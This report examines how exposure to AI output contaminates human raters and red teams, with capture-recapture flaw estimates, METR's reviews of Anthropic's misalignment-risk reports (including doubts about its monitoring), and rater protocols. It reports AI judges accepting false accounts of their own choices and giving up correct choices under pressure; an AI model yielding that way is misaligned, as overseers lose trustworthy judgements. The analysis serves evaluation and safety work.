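Researchers disagree about whether it helps to tell people what to avoid. In *Need Something Different?*, George and Wiley (2020) asked people for unusual uses of common objects. Seeing pictures of example uses made people's ideas less original, but telling them to avoid the examples reduced the harm and could sometimes make the examples useful. This result is more encouraging than those with creatures or cups, perhaps because someone listing uses for a brick can easily reject a whole idea she has just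 seen, while someone drawing a creature may not notice that she has copied a feature such as a tail.

Smith suggests in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas* that returning to a problem in a different setting may also help. Smith warns that the first ideas people consider can limit their later ones, even when someone offers those first ideas as help.

### Three ways a red team can pick up ideas

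Most of these participants were students who worked for less than an hour, whereas a professional tester may have weeks and a wide range of methods. Testers also see how the model responds, so they can drop an unproductive idea. But this feedback could strengthen the influence of a briefing, because if the approaches in it work, the team has little reason to try others.

A tester who read an earlier team's report six months ago may sincerely believe that she thought of one of its tests herself. The company may then record her result as a separate discovery, which would make the flaw look easier to find than it is.

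Prompts that a company supplies as starting points can have a similar effect even if they don't reveal earlier findings. The team learns from them which topics, languages and kinds of user the company has thought about. Two teams that start from the same prompts may find many of the same flaws without seeing each other's work.

A team can also ask a model to suggest tests. If several teams use the same model, their findings could overlap. Using models from different companies may not prevent this. Hossain and colleagues found that, when acting as judges, leading models from different companies make many of the same errors, and they might also suggest many of the same tests. A model might be especially poor at suggesting tests for weaknesses it shares with the model under test.

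### How many flaws are left?

A developer can use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws neither team has found. The method is called capture-recapture, and *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* explains how biologists use it to count animals. They catch some animals, mark them, release them, and later catch another batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 40% of the population.

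Suppose one red team finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws in the model, there must be 40 / 0.4 = 100. The general formula is

estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) / flaws in common.

Here that is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. The teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws between them, which leaves 42 unfound.

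Now suppose the second team had read the first team's report, and this raised the overlap to 20. The estimated total drops to 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 different flaws, so only 10 seem to be left. But reading the report didn't change how many flaws the model has. If it really has 100, then 50 are left, five times as many as the company thinks.

A team that has read the report may instead deliberately avoid the known flaws, which makes the overlap too small. The table shows all three cases for a model with 100 flaws.

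| What the second team did | Flaws in common | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated flaws left | Flaws really left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked separately | 12 | 58 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| Followed the first team's report | 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Avoided most of the known flaws | 4 | 66 | 300 | 234 | 34 |

In the last case, the company has found the most flaws but thinks it has the most left to find.

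A large overlap doesn't prove that one team borrowed from another, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose half of the 100 flaws are easy and half are hard, and each team finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Two teams that never communicate will each find about 35 flaws and have about 18.5 in common, so the formula will give a total of about 66 instead of 100. *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, which describes a study of sixteen engineering students, raises a similar difficulty: whether people copy examples unconsciously or would probably have used the same features anyway.

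Even when the teams work separately and all flaws are equally easy to find, the estimate is imprecise. With 12 flaws in common, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 65 to 130 for the total. The company has already found 58, so there could be fewer than 10 left or more than 70.

Software engineers have dealt with these problems for decades. In capture-recapture, several inspectors look for faults in the same code or design document, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many faults remain. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction to their field to 1992. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* explains that managers can use the estimate to decide whether to inspect again.

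Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that capture-recapture underestimates the number of faults left because its assumptions don't fully hold in software development. They proposed a correction based partly on experience. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) instead drops the assumption that inspectors work independently. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* warns that the estimates are sometimes far too high or far too low, so managers can't be sure whether to trust a particular one.

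It is often unclear whether two bad answers from a model show the same flaw. If the company groups answers broadly, the teams will seem to have more flaws in common, and the estimate will change even though the findings haven't. The basic method also assumes that the set of flaws stays the same, but a developer may update the model between one team's work and the next. The company should therefore treat the estimate as a rough guide. It shouldn't use the estimate at all if one team has read the other's findings, unless it can tell which findings came from the reading.

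### An outside review of a developer's own analysis

Outsiders also assess developers' safety arguments, and to do so they usually have to read what the developer has written. One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, covers the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The section is built around eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has considered enough kinds of threat.

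*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes an October review by three researchers at METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers made minor changes in response to its comments but didn't change their conclusions.

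They agreed that the risk was probably low, but disagreed with Anthropic about why. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

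METR's independence from Anthropic is disputed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. Gyges (2026) later argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gave METR. Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

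These ties evidently don't stop METR from criticising Anthropic in public. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported this claim. We can't tell from two critical reviews how METR would behave if it had to call for Anthropic to withdraw a model, but they are better evidence of its independence than the ties alone.

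The October reviewers were more influenced by Anthropic's ideas, as expected, since they had been asked to review its argument. They disclosed what they had read, so this is not a case of forgetting where an idea came from. But someone who has only the developer's report can find weak steps in its reasoning more easily than evidence it omits. It is especially hard to check whether Anthropic considered enough kinds of threat using a report that Anthropic organised around the ones it had considered.

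The reviewers' criticisms therefore deserve more weight than their agreement that the risk was low, as with raters who have seen a model's answer. But the missing examples show that reading more of a developer's material can make a reviewer more critical. A reviewer who had refused to read the internal version, to avoid Anthropic's influence, would not have found them.

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The group again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

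This access made the review harder for other people to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing, but readers have to trust its judgement about that evidence.

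### Should a company brief its red team?

A briefed team spends less effort rediscovering known flaws. In the earlier example, 12 of the second team's 30 findings were already known. If the company had given that team the first report and asked it to look for other flaws, the team might have found 25 new ones instead of 18. It could also have spent more time on each, checking whether an earlier fix worked or whether a minor flaw was part of a more serious one. If a company only wants to fix as many flaws as possible before a release, briefing the team is probably the better choice.

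But the 12 repeated findings were also the only basis for estimating that 42 flaws were left. If a briefed team avoids every known flaw, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no answer. The company then knows about more flaws but can no longer estimate how many remain.

An unbriefed team can also reveal gaps in the briefing. Suppose 15 of its 18 new findings involve languages that the company's report didn't cover. The company then learns about 15 flaws and a large gap in its own testing. A briefed team might have found the same gap, but Jansson and Smith's results with the measuring cup suggest that people who have seen an incomplete example are less likely to notice what it lacks.

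A company that can afford only one team could let it work unbriefed at first and brief it later. The reverse order wouldn't work, because testers can't forget what they have read. Experienced testers who know nothing about earlier findings are also hard to find, since developers and researchers publish many findings and testers read them to learn their trade. An "unbriefed" team is therefore usually one that hasn't read this company's unpublished findings, and two such teams may still have learned where to look from the same public reports.

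## Which protocols reduce contamination, and how can a team test for it?

A company can keep raters from seeing a model's output on a matter they will later judge, or it can let them see the output and hope they correct for its influence. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994) set out four conditions that such a correction requires, which *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates. People must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to change it.

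The Suez rater doesn't meet even the awareness condition, because she believes she learned the date 1859 at school and sees nothing to correct. If a manager told her that model outputs had influenced some of her answers, she might want to fix them, but she wouldn't know which ones. There would have been no influence to correct if she had never edited the answer about the canal.

People who correct for a bias without knowing its size can also go too far. In studies that Wilson and Brekke reviewed (quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, 2010), warning people about a bias sometimes removed it, sometimes led them to correct too little or too much, and sometimes had no effect. For example, people with kindness on their minds usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would, but if they realise that something arbitrary put the idea there, they often rate the stranger as less kind than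 normal. A rater who is warned that she may favour a model's answers could likewise start marking down good ones.

### Rewards, warnings and labels

Wilson and Brekke's conditions predict that rewards and warnings will do little by themselves, because they motivate people or make them aware of a bias without telling them how large it is. Wilson and colleagues tested this with anchoring. They gave students an arbitrary number, asked whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then asked them to estimate the number of physicians.

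In an experiment with 58 students, the researchers promised dinner for two to whoever answered one question most accurately. For some students that was the question about physicians, and for the others an unrelated question about rice. The arbitrary number raised estimates about equally in both groups. But students who could win the prize for the physician question thought the number had influenced them less than it had influenced other people, while the others thought it had influenced them more.

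Another experiment, with 408 students, compared seven warnings. Some students heard only that a number in their heads could influence their answers. Others also heard that a large number would raise their estimates, and one group heard, wrongly, that it would lower them. All seven groups still gave higher estimates than students who had seen no number, whose estimates averaged 219. One group gave estimates averaging 745 before the warning and lowered them when allowed to revise, but the revised estimates were still too high.

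The warnings had some effect. Three groups who were told the correct direction before comparing the number with the answer averaged between 487 and 539, while those told the wrong direction averaged 641. The students apparently adjusted in the direction they were given but could not tell how far. They also thought the number had influenced other people more than themselves. These experiments left out students who said they knew a lot about the topic, and in an earlier experiment knowledgeable students had resisted the anchor. Expert raters may therefore resist anchoring better, though this doesn't show that they remember sources better.

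Payment didn't prevent source errors either. In the 2005 experiments by Stark and colleagues, people who could earn money by avoiding plagiarism were still more likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they had improved it. A bonus for original work might discourage a rater from knowingly pasting in a chatbot's answer, but it wouldn't help her recognise a false memory.

Warnings about AI have somewhat better results. In Vicente and Matute's study, students copied fewer of an AI's errors when they knew it was wrong 20% of the time, but the benefit that remained after the AI was turned off could have been due to chance. Labels seem less effective than warnings. Annotators accepted most of GPT-4's suggestions even when they knew an AI had made them, and many readers of labelled texts later said they hadn't been given a source.

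Zindulka and colleagues suggest making it easier to remember which text was AI-generated, for example by giving that text distinct colours, animations or ways of interacting. This follows from the source monitoring framework, but they didn't test these designs. A distinctive colour also won't help after the rater has rewritten the text in black.

### Judging first

Linear sequential unmasking is a forensic procedure that controls when an examiner learns something that might bias her. A fingerprint examiner first studies the print from the crime scene and writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure restricts how she may change her first analysis afterwards and requires her to document the changes. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version for other kinds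 of evidence, in which experts start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information.

The procedure doesn't rely on the examiner's ability to ignore what she knows. Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that neither experience nor willpower protects experts from bias, and that trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it.

Plenty of evidence suggests that forensic experts need some protection from biasing information. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines found confirmation bias. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The same paper reports that random similarity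 scores from an AI shifted people's judgements of whether faces matched. These studies show how biasing information affects people, but they don't test how well the full procedure works, and nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of it.

A company could adapt the procedure for grading. A rater would read the question, write down what a good answer needs, and then grade the model's answer. She would see an AI's critique or suggested grade only after grading, and she could change her own grade if she gave a reason. The software would keep both grades, so the company could use the first when it wants her independent view and the second when it only wants the most accurate grade.

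This takes longer, and raters may defend their first grade when they ought to change it, as the experts in *EduPanel* may have done.

Judging first also protects raters only from output they haven't seen yet. People in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces always answered first, and their answers still drifted towards the AI's bias. The Suez rater wrote her reference answer with no model output in front of her, but she needed protection from something she had read the week before.

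### Keeping editors away from reference answers

To prevent carry-over from earlier work, a company could assign reference answers to people who don't edit model answers. Writers who have never seen a model's claim can't mistake it for their own, so they don't have to correct for exposure to it. They also avoid the added risk from editing, which makes people more likely to mistake a model's claims for their own.

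The main difficulty is staffing, because a company may have only two specialists on a narrow subject and may want both of them to improve the model's answers. It could instead separate the work by topic, so that a historian who edits answers about canals writes reference answers only about railways. Michael and colleagues used a similar rule for their debate judges. But after editing hundreds of answers about canals, the historian could still pick up the model's general habits and repeat them in the reference answers about railways.

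Separation works only for exposure that the company controls. A reference writer may go home and ask a chatbot about the canal, read a model-written website, or see an editor quote the model's answer in a shared chat room. Nobody seems to have measured how much separating these roles reduces contamination in practice.

If one person has to do both the editing and the reference answer, she should write the reference answer first. Waiting a week or two after the editing is a poor substitute. In the experiments by Hollins and colleagues, people who waited a week remembered nearly as many of their partner's items as people tested after a day, but were worse at recognising whose items they were.

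A much longer break might help if the rater also forgot the content, but these experiments were too short to show that. Corbett and Tangen's participants still held much of the belief two months after an AI had argued for it.

### Keeping a record of where things came from

A record of where content came from is useful even when people forget. Zindulka and colleagues recommend that writing tools keep revision histories showing which passages a person wrote and which an AI wrote. They also suggest that writers save drafts and note where the ideas came from, not just the wording. Noting the source of ideas matters because a rater can replace every word of a model's paragraph and still keep a date the model supplied.

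Noting a source during the work seems to help, though the evidence is indirect. Preston and Wegner's students stopped making extra false claims when they had to report the colour of the letters after each anagram. Asking raters to mark a model's claims while they edit might have a similar effect, but this is a guess.

A company could also save every model output a rater has seen. When she submits a reference answer, software could search those outputs for the same names, dates and figures. In the Suez case, it would find 1859 in Monday's text, and the company could ask someone else to check the date.

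A match wouldn't prove that the date came from the model, since the rater might have known it already. The search would produce many matches for ordinary facts, because nearly every answer about the canal mentions Egypt. It would miss claims that raters picked up from chatbots outside work, and raters might object to having so much of their activity recorded. Zindulka and colleagues warn that even a good record can't capture everything that influenced a person's thinking.

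They also recommend that people use AI both to develop an idea and to write it up, or for neither. Their participants named sources more accurately in these cases, but probably in large part because people who forget a source guess that the idea came from whoever wrote the sentence, and that guess is correct more often when both steps are done the same way. This protocol may give a company more accurate answers about sources, but it doesn't make the content independent of the model.

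### Asking raters to think about sources

A cheaper option is to ask raters to consider where each claim came from as they write. Marsh, Landau and Hicks found in 1997 that people made fewer errors when instructed to focus on sources. Hollins and colleagues note that checking a source takes effort, and that people may not check enough when the content is already hard to remember. A rater trying to finish a reference answer about a canal probably thinks more about the canal than about where she learned each fact.

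Instructions to think about the source will help only if doing so leads a rater to the right answer. Perfect and Stark report that people still claimed more of the ideas they had improved when researchers asked them directly about sources. When Zindulka and colleagues asked directly, participants still claimed most of the chatbot's ideas that they had written up themselves. Instructions may therefore be more useful for raters who have only read a model's claims than for those who have edited them.

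The company should also avoid asking raters for a fixed number of points. If it requires ten scoring criteria from a rater who can think of six, she may fill in the other four with things she remembers from the model's answers. Hollins and colleagues didn't require a fixed number of memories for the same reason.

### Would AI judges avoid the problem?

An AI judge doesn't normally remember its earlier judgements unless the company includes them in its prompt. So a company can start every judgement afresh, which it can't do with a person. But AI judges can be influenced in other ways. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of AI responses. Each model chose the response it thought was better and explained why. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other response and asked for further reasons.

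Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33%. The models did much better than the people in Wu's experiment, who let 91% of swapped choices pass. But the models could see their original answer and reasons, while the people saw only the swapped response.

Some models relied heavily on those written reasons to reject false reports. When Wu had the models initially state only their choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false reports rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also accepted significantly more. Six models rejected almost all false reports with or without the reasons.

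In a separate condition, Wu correctly reported the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. That median covers thirteen of the fifteen models because a coding error gave the other two a false report along with the pressure. The figure measures how often models gave up a correctly reported choice, so it isn't comparable to the 91% for people, which measures failure to object to a swap.

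All fifteen models were from 2024 and 2025, and some were small, such as GPT-4o-mini, so current models may behave differently. Still, a company that uses AI judges should probably keep them from seeing verdicts by people or other models, as it would with human raters.

Hossain and colleagues found that leading models also share many of their errors, so replacing human raters with AI could remove errors of human memory but still leave the company without an independent check.

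### A test with a planted error

A company can estimate contamination among its own raters without relying on experiments that used other tasks, such as anagrams. It can show some raters a harmless error that few people would make by themselves, then count how often the error appears in their later work.

Suppose raters edit a set of model answers about sport. For a randomly chosen half of the raters, one answer says that volleyball was invented in Vermont, when it was actually invented in Massachusetts. The other half edit an answer of similar length that doesn't mention where volleyball was invented. A week later, everyone writes several short reference answers, including one on the origins of volleyball, without a chatbot or search engine. Someone who doesn't know which group each rater was in then counts how many answers say Vermont.

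The planted error has to be plausible, because an absurd claim might never reappear, like the fictitious items in Tenpenny and colleagues' experiment, even if ordinary errors do. It should also be rare. The canal's opening date would be a poor choice, because many people could arrive at 1859 by themselves. If the error doesn't appear in other sources, a rater who secretly asks a chatbot is also unlikely to get it there.

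Suppose 18% of the exposed raters write Vermont, and 6% of the unexposed raters do. The 6% shows how often people give this answer without having seen it in the model's text. If a share c of the exposed raters took it from the model, and the rest gave it at the usual rate, then

0.18 = c + (1 − c) × 0.06.

Solving for c gives the estimated contamination:

c = (0.18 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06) ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

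Without an unexposed group, the company might attribute the whole 18% to the model. Asking the exposed raters beforehand where volleyball was invented wouldn't fix this, because the question might prompt them to look it up or pay special attention to the model's answer. Comparing them with last year's raters wouldn't work well either, since the two groups might differ in knowledge, training or use of chatbots. Randomly assigning raters to the exposed and unexposed groups leaves such differences to chance.

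The company should count every rater in the group it assigned them to, even those who corrected Vermont when they edited the answer. Those raters may know more about sport than average. Dropping them would leave the exposed group less knowledgeable than the unexposed group, so the company would overestimate contamination.

### How many raters does the test need?

A common formula gives the number of independent judgements needed in each group:

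n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

The rates in the two groups are a and b, and p is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided test at the usual 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For rates of 18% and 6%, n is about 114. The table gives n for other rates. The last row could describe a comparison task in which 40% of unexposed raters prefer the response with the planted error for some other reason, such as its style.

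| Unexposed raters who give the planted answer | Exposed raters who give it | Estimated contamination | Judgements needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 18% | 13% | 114 |
| 6% | 12% | 6% | 356 |
| 1% | 13% | 12% | 70 |
| 40% | 52% | 20% | 270 |

The test needs fewer judgements when the error is rare, and more than three times as many when the difference between the groups is halved. Detecting a 12-point difference takes more judgements with comparisons than with written answers, because comparisons produce many more matches by chance.

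These numbers are correct only if every judgement is independent, which requires each rater to supply just one. If a rater answers five questions with planted errors, her answers will probably be correlated, since some people remember more of what they read than others. With m answers per rater and a correlation of r between them, the company should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. For five answers and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so each group needs about 205 judgements, but these can come from about 41 raters instead of 114.

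A test of this size can detect contamination but not measure it precisely. With 114 judgements in each group and results of 18% and 6%, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference runs from about 4 to 20 points. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many judgements.

The company can get more information from the same raters by planting different errors in the two groups, so that each group serves as the other's control. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment with this design on doctors in training. Each group first saw two cases meant to bias later diagnoses, mixed with four unrelated cases to disguise the purpose. The biasing cases differed between the groups. Both groups then diagnosed the same eight test cases, four of which resembled one group's biasing cases and four the other's.

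For the volleyball test, one group could see the error about volleyball and the other an error about badminton. Both groups would later write about both sports. Each rater would then provide one exposed and one unexposed answer, and differences in difficulty between the two questions would largely cancel out.

The company shouldn't use the resulting 13% to correct all its labels. Raters may adopt a fact about volleyball more or less easily than a view about medical ethics, and editing an error may affect them more than reading it. A separate test for each major kind of task would be safer. Even then, the company could only adjust averages, because the test can't show whether a particular rater got a particular answer from the model.

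### Asking where the answer came from

The difference between the groups shows how much exposure changed the answers, but not whether raters were wrong about the source. To find that out, the company has to ask both groups where they learned each of several claims, including true ones so that the planted error doesn't stand out. It should wait until they have finished writing, since asking earlier could make them unusually careful.

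Suppose each group has 200 raters. Of these, 36 exposed and 12 unexposed raters write Vermont, and they give the following sources.

| Where the rater says the answer came from | Exposed | Unexposed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| She already knew it before starting the work | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| She read it in a model's answer at work | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| She guessed or doesn't know | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 12 | 24 |

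The 12 extra raters who say they already knew it are the evidence of source misattribution. They make up 6% of the exposed group, though with this many raters the true figure could be from about 1% to 11%. The eight who name the model remember the source correctly, but their answers are still contaminated if the company uses them to check that model. The four extra guesses could reflect a vague memory, or a name that came to mind easily because the raters had seen it recently.

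Without the unexposed group, the company would have counted all 18 raters who said they already knew the planted error. Six unexposed raters said the same, although they had not been shown it. They may have learned the error elsewhere, or guessed and then felt that they had known it.

The source question is less useful for learned habits, because a habit needn't involve a specific claim that the rater could trace to the model. A rater who has picked up a model's harshness towards short answers may honestly say that her grades reflect her own judgement. To detect this habit, the company could show one group grades with that bias and another group fair grades, then have everyone grade new answers that no model has graded. Vicente and Matute did something similar with their evenly split pictures of tissue. If the first group marks short answers down more than the second, its members have probably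 learned a general rule, because they can't be recalling the model's grades for those answers.

Using both tests would help the company choose a remedy. If raters repeat the planted fact and say they already knew it, keeping editors away from reference answers on the same topic should help. If raters have learned to grade harshly, changing the topic won't be enough, and the company may need raters who haven't worked with that model.

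### Consent and debriefing

Planting errors in people's work is a form of deception, so raters should agree to it in general terms beforehand. For example, the company could ask whether they are willing to take part in quality research over the next two months, and tell them that some material may contain deliberate mistakes. The notice may make them more careful than usual and lower the estimate of contamination, but it shouldn't bias the comparison between the two groups if both receive it.

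Wu used a similar approach in the choice blindness experiment. Participants consented through the recruitment platform, and afterwards they read a full written explanation of the deception and could withdraw their data without losing their pay. Nobody withdrew. Raters who depend on a company for regular work may find it harder to refuse than people who sign up for one study. The company should therefore let them decline without losing work, and shouldn't use individual results to judge their performance.

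The debriefing also has to correct the error. Otherwise the company will have taught some raters a false fact that they may use in later reference answers. A correction may not be enough, because people sometimes hold on to a belief after learning that the information behind it was false. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* recommends awareness training and counter-speech. After the test, the company could state the right answer, explain how the false memory might arise, and ask about the fact again a few weeks later. It should also keep all answers containing the planted error out of its training data.

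A company that can't test every protocol could start with those that prevent exposure. The table shows how each would apply to the main kinds of work, and whether researchers have tested it with AI content.

| Protocol | Rating | Judging debates | Red teaming | Tested with AI content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge or write first | Write the reference answer before editing; grade before seeing an AI's grade | Record a starting belief | Start without a briefing | Partly. First judgements still drifted with repeated exposure |
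| Separate people or topics | Keep editors away from references on the same topic | Use a new judge when a topic returns | Keep teams from reading each other's findings | No |
| Record sources during the work | Save the outputs each rater sees | Keep searchable transcripts | Note where each idea for a test came from | No |
| Ask people to focus on sources | Ask about each important claim | Ask which debater made a claim | Ask whether a test came from a report | Not as a remedy. People still made many errors when asked directly |
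| Pay people to avoid errors | Might deter deliberate copying | Little reason to expect a benefit | Might deter deliberate copying | No |
| Label AI text and warn about errors | Use with other protocols | Use with other protocols | Label ideas that a model suggested | Yes. Warnings may help somewhat, but labels did little |
| Use AI judges | Hide other verdicts from them | Hide other verdicts from them | Not a substitute for an independent team | Yes, for false reports and pressure, but not for memory of earlier work |
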